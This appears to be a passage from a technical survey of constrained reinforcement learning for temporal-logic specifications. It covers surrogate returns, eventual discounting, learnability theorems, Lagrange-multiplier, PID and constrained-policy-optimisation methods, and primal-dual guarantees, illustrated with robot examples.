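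J_φ = −E[ v₀ + 0.99 v₁ + 0.99² v₂ + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ v₁₀₀₀ ]

where v_k is 1 if the window ending at step k violates the requirement and 0 otherwise. The threshold is −40.

| Violating windows | Surrogate return | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The first 50 | −39.5 | Yes |
| The first 51 | −40.1 | No |
| All from step 500 to step 1000 | −0.65 | Yes |
| All | −100 | No |

About 51 violating windows at the start of the run use up the whole allowance, while 501 in the second half use almost none of it. A robot could patrol correctly for 400 steps and then park for the remaining 600, which would violate the formula in every run but have little effect on the surrogate return.

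The early windows cause a second problem. Before step 99, copies of the starting position fill the gaps in each window. The robot always starts outside both regions, so these windows count as violations until it has visited both, even though the first window the formula covers ends at step 99. A robot that completes its first pair of visits at step 95 and then keeps to the schedule satisfies the formula, but its surrogate return is −61.5.

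The drive to the regions therefore uses much of the allowance of 40. From the middle of the starting area, the shortest path that touches both regions is about 3.2 units long. At full speed this takes 33 steps and uses 28 of the allowance. The remaining 12 is enough for every window from about step 215 onwards to violate the requirement. Neither meeting the threshold nor satisfying the formula guarantees the other.

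In Ikemoto and Ushio's 2022 simulations, the share of runs that satisfied the formula rose with the surrogate return. The return was a useful training signal, but meeting the threshold on it did not guarantee that runs would satisfy the formula.

An undiscounted count of violating windows, starting at the first full window, would bound the probability that a run violates the formula. Every violating run contains at least one violating window, so this probability is at most the expected number of such windows. A threshold of −0.1 would therefore ensure that at least 90% of runs satisfy the formula. This threshold is conservative. A policy that violates 50 windows in 1% of its runs has an expected count of 0.5 and fails the threshold, although it satisfies the formula 99% of the time. With discounting, a single violation at step 1000 adds only 0.00004 to a run's count, so the same guarantee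 would need a threshold of about −0.000004.

Ikemoto and Ushio's second task had the opposite form. The robot had to spend 50 consecutive positions in one of the two regions at some point, finishing by step 499. The surrogate gave a reward of 1 for every window of 50 positions spent entirely in one region, with the same discount and a threshold of 35. A robot that completed its first such stay at step 400 and remained there would satisfy the formula but earn only 1.1. To earn 35, it would have to complete the stay by about step 102 and then remain in the region, neither of which the formula requires.

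Here, meeting the threshold of 35 on average requires at least about 64% of runs to satisfy the formula. A run that violates it scores essentially zero, and no run can score more than about 55, because the robot needs about 10 steps to drive to a region and 49 more to complete the stay.

### Endless runs and eventual discounting

An endless patrol has no last step at which to give the reward. It satisfies its formula if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often, so an obvious surrogate is a reward of 1 for each visit, discounted in the usual way.

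Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this can select the wrong policy. Action A leads to a cycle that visits an accepting state every second step, forever. Action B leads with probability α to a cycle that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Only A is certain to satisfy the formula. The discounted returns are

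A: 1/(1 − γ²)
B: α/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A earns 50 and B earns 60, so training would select B and fail in 40% of runs. In general B wins when α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). (The paper says that α above 1/2 is enough for every γ, but that is true only in the limit as γ approaches 1.)

Ordinary discounting favours B because its visits come more often, and the formula does not require frequent visits. Eventual discounting removes this preference by applying the discount only at accepting states:

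V = E[ Σ_i Γ_i · 1(accepting state at step i) ]
Γ_i = γ^(number of accepting visits before step i)

The first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however long the robot takes between them. A run with infinitely many visits earns 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. In the example, A now earns 100 and B earns 60.

A run that makes k visits and then fails earns (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). If P is the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula, multiplying V by 1 − γ gives

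(1 − γ)V = P + (1 − P) · E[ 1 − γᵏ | the run violates φ ]

The second term is never negative, so the scaled return is always at least the satisfaction probability. Voloshin, Verma and Yue prove that the excess is at most ln(1/γ) times the expected number of visits in violating runs.

This excess can be large enough to make a threshold meaningless. Consider a robot that always completes 200 rounds of its patrol and then breaks down permanently. With γ = 0.99, its scaled return is 0.87, so it would meet a threshold of 0.85 without ever satisfying the formula. With γ = 0.9999, the scaled return falls to 0.02. To choose γ safely, the designer needs to know how many rounds a run might complete before failing.

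Eventual discounting is easier to defend as an objective than as a constraint. The policy with the highest V falls short of the best possible satisfaction probability by at most 2m ln(1/γ), where m is the largest expected number of visits that any policy makes in its violating runs. If m were 200, γ = 0.9999 would limit the shortfall to 0.04. But m depends on the environment, which a model-free learner doesn't know.

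### Why no finite amount of data is enough

Better discounting cannot remove this dependence on the unknown environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula has a "probably approximately correct" learning algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ the user picks, such an algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best satisfaction probability. It must do so after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions.

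The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. A robot in state g must eventually reach state h. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in g, while action 2 leads to a trap with probability p and otherwise leaves it in g. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. In both environments, repeating the correct action takes the robot to h with probability 1, and repeating the other takes it to the trap with probability 1.

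Until the learner has seen the robot leave g at least once, it can only guess. The chance of seeing nothing in N samples is (1 − p)^N, and an algorithm that works in both environments needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 samples if p is 0.01, about 23,000 if p is 0.0001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no N chosen in advance is large enough for every environment. The bound also holds when the learner has a simulator that can start from any state.

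A deadline changes the result because transitions too rare to find then have little effect on whether the robot succeeds. If the robot must reach h within 100 steps and p is 0.0001, even the right action succeeds in only 1% of runs, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most 0.01. The wheeled robot's specification has a deadline at step T, so it is in the learnable class. However, the positive half of the theorem assumes finitely many states, and the robot's position is continuous.

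*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves the negative result for the two simplest tasks, reaching a target and avoiding a danger. It also shows that no general translation of either task into discounted rewards guarantees that a policy that is nearly optimal for the rewards is nearly optimal for the task.

The probability of satisfying a requirement over an endless run can change abruptly when a transition probability changes only slightly. Suppose a robot's action leads into danger with probability p at each step. If p is 0, the robot stays safe forever with probability 1, but if p is one in a million, that probability drops to 0 because the robot is certain to reach the danger eventually. With a reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99, the same change would lower the expected discounted total only from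 100 to 99.99.

These theorems rule out guarantees that hold in every environment, but learning can still succeed in a particular one. The existing algorithms that Yang and colleagues tested in 2021 found good policies in the two-action example, but the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A user who doesn't know p can't tell whether training has gone on long enough.

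### Assumptions that restore guarantees

The most direct remedy is to assume a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If no transition is rarer than 0.01, a learner that has tried an action 459 times in some state has at least a 99% chance of having seen any given possible outcome. Voloshin, Le and colleagues make this assumption in their 2022 paper. They also assume that the learner can sample the next state for any state and action it chooses, and that every action has a positive cost, so a policy can't cycle forever without accumulating cost. With high probability, their algorithm returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is close to the maximum and whose cost is close to the lowest among policies that reach that maximum.

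In a 2022 test based on the game Pac-Man, the algorithm found a good policy after about 11 samples of each state and action. In theory, it needed about 350 just to identify the parts of the environment where the robot could satisfy the formula forever.

A policy of this kind can satisfy an endless requirement in a way the designer would dislike. Suppose a short loop costs 4 per step, and a longer loop, the only one that passes an accepting state, costs 6 per step. A policy that takes the longer loop once in every thousand rounds on average still visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1, and it costs about 4.003 per step. Taking the longer loop even less often lowers the cost further. Voloshin, Le and colleagues suggest putting time limits into the formula, or adding a cost that favours frequent visits.

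*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses a threshold instead of the maximum. The goal is to maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another infinitely often with probability at least q. For example, a robot might maximise the probability that it keeps serving a group of sites, subject to at least a 90% probability that it also keeps returning to its charger.

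They too assume that the learner can sample any state and action. The learner must also know a bound B on how long the robot takes to settle into the set of states where it will stay, and a lower bound p on the probabilities of certain transitions inside such sets. The number of samples for each state and action then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

1/p + B/ε²

With p = 0.01, B = 50 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 100 and the second is 20,000. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, and that knowing B alone is not enough. The tolerance ε also applies to the constraint, so with q = 0.9 the guaranteed probability is 0.85.

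Endless runs also change what kind of randomness a policy needs. Suppose the robot can wait in a safe state or leave it, and leaving leads with equal chance to the target or to a forbidden state. If the probability of avoiding the forbidden state must be at least 0.9, the best policy leaves in 20% of runs. Choosing at random at every step can't achieve this, because with any fixed nonzero chance of leaving, the robot eventually leaves. It has to choose at random once, at the start, and keep to that choice.

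If the designer knows no such bounds, an algorithm can guess them and gradually improve the guesses. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task of reaching a target in an environment with finitely many states. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it runs enough simulations to bring both the error and the chance of failure below 1/2ᵏ if that assumption is true. The assumption is true from some stage on, and the failure probabilities of all later stages have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail. There are also only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so a small enough error rules out all but the optimal ones.

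With probability 1, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies after some finite stage, but the user doesn't know which stage that is. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the value of the best policy began to converge only around stage 16, so for many stages the user had an optimal policy but no proof that it was optimal. Wagner and colleagues similarly use growing guesses and prove convergence in the limit for their constrained problem.

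These three methods are model-based because they estimate how the environment behaves. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives a model-free method that learns from a single run without resetting the robot. The method replaces discounted rewards with the long-run average reward per step. It can also maximise an average task reward among the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the requirement. The paper proves that the method converges in the limit but gives no bound on how long this takes.

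The method assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the robot can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other, so it can never break down for good. It also assumes that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate the formula. This allows "keep returning to the charger" but rules out "never touch the obstacle", which a single collision violates. The closest formula that the method accepts is F G (d_obs > 0.5), which requires only that the collisions eventually stop.

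## Actor-critic training with a learned multiplier

A designer who has chosen a threshold ℓ for the surrogate return J_φ still needs an algorithm that finds the policy and the multiplier λ. In 2022 Ikemoto and Ushio used an actor-critic method, which trains several neural networks together. The actor is the policy. It receives the augmented state z, here the robot's position and heading plus a flag for each sub-formula, and outputs an action a. Two critics estimate what will follow:

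- Q_r(z, a) is the discounted task reward that the policy will collect if it takes action a in state z and then continues as usual.
- Q_φ(z, a) is the same quantity for the specification reward r_φ.

If a single critic estimated the weighted sum of the two rewards, its estimates would go out of date whenever λ changed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep separate critics for this reason. The rule that adjusts λ also needs a separate estimate of J_φ.

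### One training step

The simpler version of the method extends deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which the actor μ always gives the same action for a given state. After each step of the robot, the program does the following:

1. It stores the step (z, a, z′, r, r_φ) in a replay buffer, which keeps the latest 100,000 steps. The action a includes some random noise for exploration.
2. It draws 64 stored steps at random and adjusts each critic to reduce the squared gap between its estimate and a target. The targets are r + γ Q_r(z′, μ(z′)) and r_φ + γ Q_φ(z′, μ(z′)).
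3. It adjusts the actor to reduce the average of −( Q_r(z, μ(z)) + λ Q_φ(z, μ(z)) ) over the same steps.
4. It adjusts λ to reduce λ ( Q_φ(z₀, μ(z₀)) − ℓ ), where z₀ is a starting state.

The targets in step 2 come from copies of the networks, whose weights move only 1% of the way towards the current weights at each step. Without the copies, a large change to a critic would also change its own target, and training could oscillate.

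In step 3, the program differentiates each critic's estimate with respect to the action, and the action with respect to the actor's parameters θ. It needs no derivatives of the environment, so the method remains model-free. For example, if turning slightly faster lowers Q_r by 0.02 and raises Q_φ by 0.03, the weighted sum falls by 0.005 when λ is 0.5 and rises by 0.01 when λ is 1. The actor therefore learns to turn more slowly in the first case and faster in the second.

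Step 4 is a gradient step on λ. With a learning rate η, it amounts to

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( ℓ − Q_φ(z₀, μ(z₀)) ) )

If the threshold is −40 and the critic predicts −55 from the initial state, the prediction falls 15 short and λ rises. If the critic predicts −30, λ falls.

The second version extends SAC, which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. Its actor π outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and its loss is the average of

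α log π(a|z) − ( Q_r(z, a) + λ Q_φ(z, a) )

The first term is smaller when the policy spreads its choices widely, which helps it to explore. Training also adjusts the weight α. If the policy becomes less random than a preset level, α rises. The target for the task critic includes the bonus for randomness:

r + γ ( Q_r(z′, a′) − α log π(a′|z′) )

Here a′ is an action drawn from the policy at z′. The target for the specification critic is r_φ + γ Q_φ(z′, a′), without the bonus, so the program can compare Q_φ directly with ℓ.

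### Starting with the specification alone

At first, an untrained robot almost never satisfies the formula, while the fuel term gives it an immediate signal to stop moving. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore split training into two phases. In the first, the actor's loss contains only Q_φ (plus the randomness term in SAC). The task critic also trains during this phase, but λ stays at its initial value of 1. In the second phase, the actor uses the full loss and λ begins to change. By then, the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps from a policy already trained on the specification.

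The 2022 experiments trained SAC on the recurrence and stabilisation tasks, where meeting the threshold guarantees less than the formula requires. Each training run lasted 600,000 steps, or about 600 episodes of the recurrence task or 1,200 of the stabilisation task. The task reward combined fuel use with a penalty for leaving the floor. Ikemoto and Ushio compared training with and without a first phase of 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each.

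| Task | Full loss from the start | 300,000 steps on the specification first |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence, threshold −40 | The surrogate return took many steps to approach −40, and the task return gradually fell | The surrogate return came near −40 relatively quickly, and the policy then adapted to the task reward |
| Stabilisation, threshold 35 | The surrogate return stayed far below 35, while the task return stayed above −20 | The surrogate return came near 35 |

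The method probably fails on stabilisation because the robot earns a specification reward only after 50 consecutive positions in one region. Until that happens, every stored r_φ is practically zero, so Q_φ is about equal for all actions. A larger λ scales up Q_φ but still gives the actor little basis for choosing between actions. Meanwhile, the robot learns from Q_r to save fuel by staying near its start, at least one unit from either region.

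The robot eventually found successful behaviour on recurrence, but λ had grown large by then. Ikemoto and Ushio report that the specification term came to dominate the actor's loss, so the policy practically ignored fuel. This may have lasted because λ changes slowly under their settings. The optimiser, Adam, scales each change by the recent size of the gradient, so a learning rate of 0.00001 moves λ by about 0.00001 per step whether the constraint is missed by 5 or by 60. If the robot missed the constraint for 300,000 steps, λ could climb from 1 to about 4. It would then need about as many steps above the threshold to come back down.

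The two-phase method changes the actor's objective abruptly when it switches phases. Ikemoto and Ushio note that this can make learning unstable for a while and suggest introducing the new objective gradually.

On both tasks, the success rate, measured over 100 test runs, rose along with the surrogate return.

### Critics that are too optimistic

Ikemoto and Ushio then used the two-phase method to train policies on the recurrence task with DDPG, SAC and TD3 (an extension of DDPG). All three algorithms improved the task return in the second phase. The surrogate returns of TD3 and SAC exceeded the threshold of −40, but DDPG's stayed far below it. Here they compared only the task and surrogate returns, which don't show how often each policy satisfied the formula.

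DDPG probably failed because its critics overestimated the values of actions. The actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, which favours actions whose estimates are too high. If two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 9 or 11 with equal chance, the higher estimate averages 10.5. The critic's target uses the estimated value of the action that the actor chooses, so the error feeds into later estimates.

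Clipped double Q-learning trains two copies of each critic and uses the lower estimate in the target. In the example, a second critic with independent errors would bring the average down to 9.75. The method therefore tends to underestimate slightly, which does less harm than overestimating because the actor avoids actions with low estimates.

TD3 also differs from DDPG by adding noise to the actions in the targets and updating the actor only every second step. A further test isolated double Q-learning by removing it from SAC. This version still reached a surrogate return near −40 in the first phase, but its return got worse in the second.

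Overestimation is especially harmful when the program learns a multiplier, because step 4 uses the same critic. If the true surrogate return is −60 and Q_φ predicts −35, the constraint appears to be met. The program then lowers λ, and the policy gives even more weight to fuel. Ikemoto and Ushio mention only the general effect of biased critics, but this effect on λ follows from the loss they use to train it. The program could avoid it by adjusting λ according to returns measured on recent runs, as Stooke and colleagues do, but that signal is noisier.

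### Why the multiplier overshoots

With perfectly accurate critics, λ can still swing back and forth, because it depends on the whole history of the shortfall x = ℓ − J_φ. A small model shows the effect. Let the pressure to save fuel increase the shortfall at a rate of 1, and let the multiplier reduce it at a rate of λ:

dx/dt = 1 − λ
dλ/dt = η x

The right value is λ = 1, which holds the shortfall steady at zero. If training starts with x = 0 and λ = 0, however, the solution is

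x = sin(√η t) / √η
λ = 1 − cos(√η t)

With η = 0.01, the shortfall oscillates indefinitely between 10 and −10, with a period of about 63. When the policy first gets back to the threshold, λ has reached 2, twice its correct value, so the policy overshoots and wastes fuel. Later λ drops to 0 and the violations return. Real training usually has some damping, but Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the simulated environments they tried. They point out that engineers call the standard update integral control, because λ is proportional to the accumulated error.

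Their remedy is PID control, a common method in engineering that combines three terms:

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Here Δ is the current shortfall, and I is the running sum of shortfalls, which the program keeps from falling below zero. ∂ is the increase in the shortfall since the previous update, or zero if the shortfall has fallen. The user chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term K_P Δ raises λ as soon as a violation appears and lowers it as the violation shrinks. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises λ while the shortfall is growing, even before the policy crosses the threshold. The integral term K_I I is needed because only it can keep λ above zero once the shortfall has vanished.

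In the small model, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.1 makes the otherwise endless oscillation die out quickly. The shortfall peaks at about 5.5, overshoots zero to −0.9, and then peaks again at only 0.15.

In 2020 Stooke and colleagues added these terms to PPO and tested the modified algorithm in Safety Gym, where simulated robots cross an arena to reach goals and incur a cost for touching a hazard. The hardest robot to control had four legs and 12 joints. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high. Raising the learning rate of the ordinary update also removed it, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the first overshoot.

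They also divide the weighted objective in the policy's update by 1 + λ, because otherwise a multiplier of 99 would make the policy's steps up to 100 times as large. Optionally, they rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would normally require a multiplier 10 times as large and new values for K_P, K_I and K_D. With the rescaling, training was almost identical when the rewards were multiplied or divided by 10.

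The integral term still causes problems when the first policy is far from safe. In the recurrence task, a robot that never visits the regions has a surrogate return of about −100, which is 60 below the threshold. After 100 such updates, the running sum of shortfalls would be 6,000. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of past shortfalls, which never exceeds 60 here.

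But if the shortfall stayed at zero, the average would decay to zero and so would λ, and the policy would return to violating the specification to save fuel. In the small model with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, the policy settles where 0.11x = 1, with a permanent shortfall of about 9. The average therefore prevents the early build-up but leaves a lasting violation whenever the right multiplier is not zero. Larger constants reduce this violation but don't remove it. Ikemoto and Ushio's first phase instead avoids the build-up by holding λ fixed until the policy has learned something about the specification.

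### Computing a new multiplier for every update

Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and three colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the lag by solving for the multiplier from scratch at each update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* looks for the change Δθ in the policy's parameters that solves

maximise g · Δθ
subject to c + b · Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the expected return and the expected cost. The number c is how far the current cost exceeds its limit. For a specification, the cost is −J_φ and c is the shortfall ℓ − J_φ. The matrix H describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the parameters, so the last condition keeps the step inside the trust region. The solution is a step in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is the multiplier.

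As an example of the rule with two parameters, suppose g = (3, 4), b = (1, 0), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005. The step can then be up to 0.1 long, and only the first parameter affects the cost.

| Current cost | Multiplier ν | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | 0 | (0.06, 0.08) |
| 0.02 below the limit | 2.2 | (0.02, 0.098) |
| 0.05 above the limit | 5.3 | (−0.05, 0.087) |
| 0.2 above the limit | No solution | (−0.1, 0) |

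In the second row, the policy improves its return but stops exactly at the limit. In the third, it moves back to the limit and uses the rest of the step to gain reward. In the last row, no step of length 0.1 can repair the violation, so the algorithm ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows. Because g, b and H are estimated from sampled runs, and the straight-line predictions hold only for small steps, the program checks each step against those runs and shortens it if necessary.

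The method comes with a guarantee. If each update solved the original problem exactly, without the straight-line approximation, the new policy's cost would exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. A stricter update does guarantee that every policy meets the constraint, but the paper's authors expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

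In the 2017 experiments on constrained policy optimisation, a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. In another task, the point mass and the four-legged robot collected apples and avoided bombs. Constrained policy optimisation kept the constraint cost close to its limit in every task. A learned multiplier with the same trust region usually met the constraint in the end but often over- or under-corrected during training. On the circle task, the four-legged robot approximately met the constraint until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

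Later results narrowed this advantage. According to Stooke and colleagues, a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym found that simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed constrained policy optimisation. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that ordinary trust regions can themselves make training oscillate around the constraint, and proposes trust regions that contain only safe policies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes constrained policy optimisation as more complex to implement than PPO with a multiplier. It also notes that multiplier methods allow violations while λ is still adapting, so physical systems often need separate safeguards.

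### Do these remedies work for temporal logic?

No published work seems to have tested constrained policy optimisation or a PID multiplier with a temporal-logic constraint. The original experiments constrained contact with hazards or entry into unsafe areas, which can be detected from the current state alone. Both methods should also apply to a temporal-logic specification, because J_φ is an ordinary expected sum once the state includes the memory needed to track the specification.

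Rare success would remain a problem. When the reward comes only with success and every attempt in a batch fails, the estimated gradient b is zero. The recovery step then has no direction, and changing the multiplier can't give it one. Training first on the specification alone doesn't solve this either, unless exploration sometimes succeeds or the reward gives credit for partial progress.

Recent work on temporal logic still uses the ordinary integral update. Zhang and colleagues give each driving rule its own multiplier λ_k and raise it when the measured cost of breaking that rule exceeds the rule's limit. Their 2026 comparisons include neither constrained policy optimisation nor PID control. The results suggest that the multipliers did not always have time to work. In simulated driving with a strict cost limit of 0.02, the average cost was 0.25 after 100,000 steps, and the final multiplier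 was only 0.03. With a limit of 0.1, the average cost was 0.08 and the multiplier had fallen to zero, as it should when the policy meets the constraint. (This reading assumes that the paper measures limits and average costs in the same units.)

The effect of the multiplier's learning rate was unclear. Learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01 gave collision rates of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.23, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.10 over three seeds. In a second environment, a navigation task, Zhang and colleagues changed the learning rate and the cost limit together, so their effects can't be separated.

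Their convergence theorem doesn't show that violations disappear. It bounds the average size of the multiplier's adjustments, before multiplication by the learning rate, but part of the bound is the largest possible gap between the cost and its limit. No adjustment can exceed that gap anyway, and this part does not shrink with more training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, two algorithms that learn a policy and a multiplier from human judgements converge to the global optimum at polynomial rates, provided that some policy meets the constraint by some margin.

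### Spreading a violation over the whole run

Ikemoto and Ushio's formulas allow a specification reward at every step. Other formulas may allow only a single score at the end of the run. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) turns that score into costs for individual steps, which SAC with a multiplier can use.

A run that satisfies the formula costs 0. A violating run with robustness ρ costs

m + (1 − m) · min(−ρ, D) / D

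The constant m, between 0 and 1, is the fixed part of the cost of any violation. The rest of the cost grows with the depth of the violation, up to a maximum depth D. With m = 0.5 and D = 0.4, a run that enters an obstacle to a depth of 0.2 has a cost of 0.75. The program then assigns the run's full cost to each of its steps. If a state-action pair occurs in several stored runs, its cost is the average over those runs.

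For example, a left turn in front of the obstacle might occur in four stored runs, one of which ends in a collision with a cost of 0.75. The average cost of the left turn is then 0.19. If a right turn at the same place led to such a collision in three of four runs, its average cost would be 0.56. The learner can therefore prefer the left turn, although neither turn is itself a violation. When states are continuous, the same state-action pair almost never recurs exactly, so the critic network has to average over similar pairs. The state also includes the state of an automaton for the formula, so the critic can distinguish steps before a violation from steps after it.

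The limit on the average cost is slightly less than m/N, where N is the number of runs sampled from the current policy. A run that violates the formula costs at least m, so even one violation puts the average above the limit. If N is small, a policy that occasionally violates the formula can still meet the limit, because the sample may contain no violations.

Spreading the cost over a run is imprecise because a harmless early action receives the same cost as the mistake that caused the violation, and the learner needs many runs to distinguish the two. The replay buffer also contains runs from older policies, so an action may keep a high cost because of later mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.

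Cho and colleagues tested the method within a larger system that infers the formula from demonstrations and then trains a policy to obey it. The tasks were navigating among coloured regions, wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. In its training environments, the system had lower violation rates than all five alternatives, though its rate reached 32.5% on one navigation task. In new environments, it violated the true formula in 63.3% of peg-insertion runs. Most alternatives exceeded 85.9% in the new environments, and the system's violations were very slight. Cho and colleagues attribute the system's high rate partly to the multiplier method, which softens the constraint in favour of reward.

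Their paper also gives much lower rates, between 0 and 18.5%, for one example from each task. Those figures include only runs that satisfied the inferred formula, so they measure how well the system recovered the formula and exclude the policy's failures to obey it. On a real robot arm, policies trained for four hours inserted the peg into holes at three new angles. None of the experiments compares spread costs with a single cost at the end, so the effect of spreading them is unknown.

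In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) avoid summed costs, arguing that a long sum of future costs is unnecessarily difficult to predict when the question is whether the run will ever become unsafe. Their safety critic instead predicts the lowest future robustness of the current safety condition, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those with predicted robustness above zero. This needs no multiplier or task-specific cost limit. But the formal constraint applies to the average of the lowest values, so, as with a threshold on mean robustness, a policy can meet it and still fail often. The reward comes from completing the specification's goals, so the method doesn't accommodate a separate objective such as saving fuel.

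## Methods with a proven bound on satisfaction

Ikemoto and Ushio's actor-critic method has no proof that the final policy will meet its threshold. Kalagarla and colleagues gave such a proof in 2021 for problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm treats the policy and the multiplier as opponents in a repeated game. Other researchers have tried to guarantee satisfaction in every training run, which requires some prior knowledge of the environment.

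### The policy and the multiplier as opponents

Let C be the policy's expected cost, such as fuel, and let J_φ be its satisfaction probability, which the flag *fin* turns into an expected sum. The game is played over

L = C + λ (ℓ − J_φ)

One player chooses the policy and wants L to be small. The other chooses λ, between 0 and a cap B, and wants L to be large. Each round has three steps:

1. A model-free learner trains a policy to minimise the cost plus λ times the probability of violation. Any such learner will do, and Kalagarla and colleagues used Q-learning.
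2. The program runs this policy many times to estimate J_φ and the shortfall x = ℓ − J_φ.
3. It updates λ by exponentiated gradient, with a learning rate η:

λ ← B λ e^{ηx} / ( λ e^{ηx} + B − λ )

The multiplier λ starts at B/2. With B = 10 and η = 1, a shortfall of 0.1 raises λ from 5 to 5.25, but would raise it from 9 to only 9.09. After any number of rounds, λ equals B / (1 + e^{−ηS}), where S is the sum of all shortfalls so far. As in the ordinary update, λ depends on S, but here it always stays between 0 and B.

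Exponentiated gradient is a "no-regret" algorithm, which means that its average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The average regret is the difference between the average payoff that the best fixed λ would have achieved in hindsight and the average payoff that the algorithm achieved. Le, Voloshin and Yue had used the same game to learn from a fixed set of recorded data in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019). They point out that solving the constrained problem exactly would require an infinite cap on λ, but gradient-based algorithms of this kind generally need λ to be bounded.

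### Occupancy measures and strong duality

The last round's policy is a poor choice for deployment. Q-learning returns a deterministic policy for a fixed λ, but the best constrained policy may have to be random, as with the wheeled robot's two routes. The rounds can alternate between policies that are too cautious and policies that violate the threshold, so the algorithm returns an average over the policies from all rounds.

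It averages occupancy measures. The occupancy measure q_h(z, a) is the probability that, at step h, a run is in augmented state z and the policy takes action a. A table of such numbers is valid if none is negative, the probability at the first step is all on the starting state, and the probability of being in each later state matches what flows into it:

Σ_a q_{h+1}(z′, a) = Σ_{z,a} P(z′|z, a) q_h(z, a)

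Any valid table gives a policy, which chooses action a in state z with probability q_h(z, a) / Σ_b q_h(z, b).

If the occupancy measures are exact, the combined policy has the same expected cost and satisfaction probability as choosing one of the original policies at random before each run. Averaging the action probabilities directly would give a different result. Suppose one policy reaches a junction in 90% of runs and turns left there, while another reaches it in 10% of runs and turns right. If each is chosen for half the runs, 45% of all runs turn left at the junction and 5% turn right, so the combined policy turns left in 90% of its visits. Averaging the action probabilities would make it turn left in only half of them.

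The validity conditions on the tables are linear, and so are the cost and the satisfaction probability, since each is a sum of visit probabilities times per-step amounts. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, and strong duality holds, so L has the same optimal value whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first. For some λ ≥ 0, the minimum of L over policies equals the cost of the best constrained policy. The algorithm does not need the transition probabilities P that appear in the flow equation.

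### What the proof guarantees

Most of the proof follows from two facts. Let C* be the cost of the best policy that meets the threshold. In each round, the learner could have chosen that policy, which has no shortfall, so L in that round is at most C* plus the learner's error ε_br. The no-regret property then means that no fixed λ would have made the average of L much larger. Leaving aside estimation errors, the averaged policy satisfies

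C + λx ≤ C* + ε_br + ε_reg, for every λ from 0 to B

where ε_reg is the average regret. Setting λ = 0 shows that the cost is close to the optimum. Setting λ = B shows that the shortfall x is at most (C* + ε_br + ε_reg)/B, because the cost can't be negative.

Kalagarla and colleagues' theorem adds the errors from estimating the visit probabilities and uses looser constants:

shortfall ≤ (2H + 3) ε_oe + 2 ( C̄(H + 1) + ε_ol + ε_est ) / B
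extra cost ≤ C̄ (2H + 3) ε_oe + ε_reg + ε_br + ε_est

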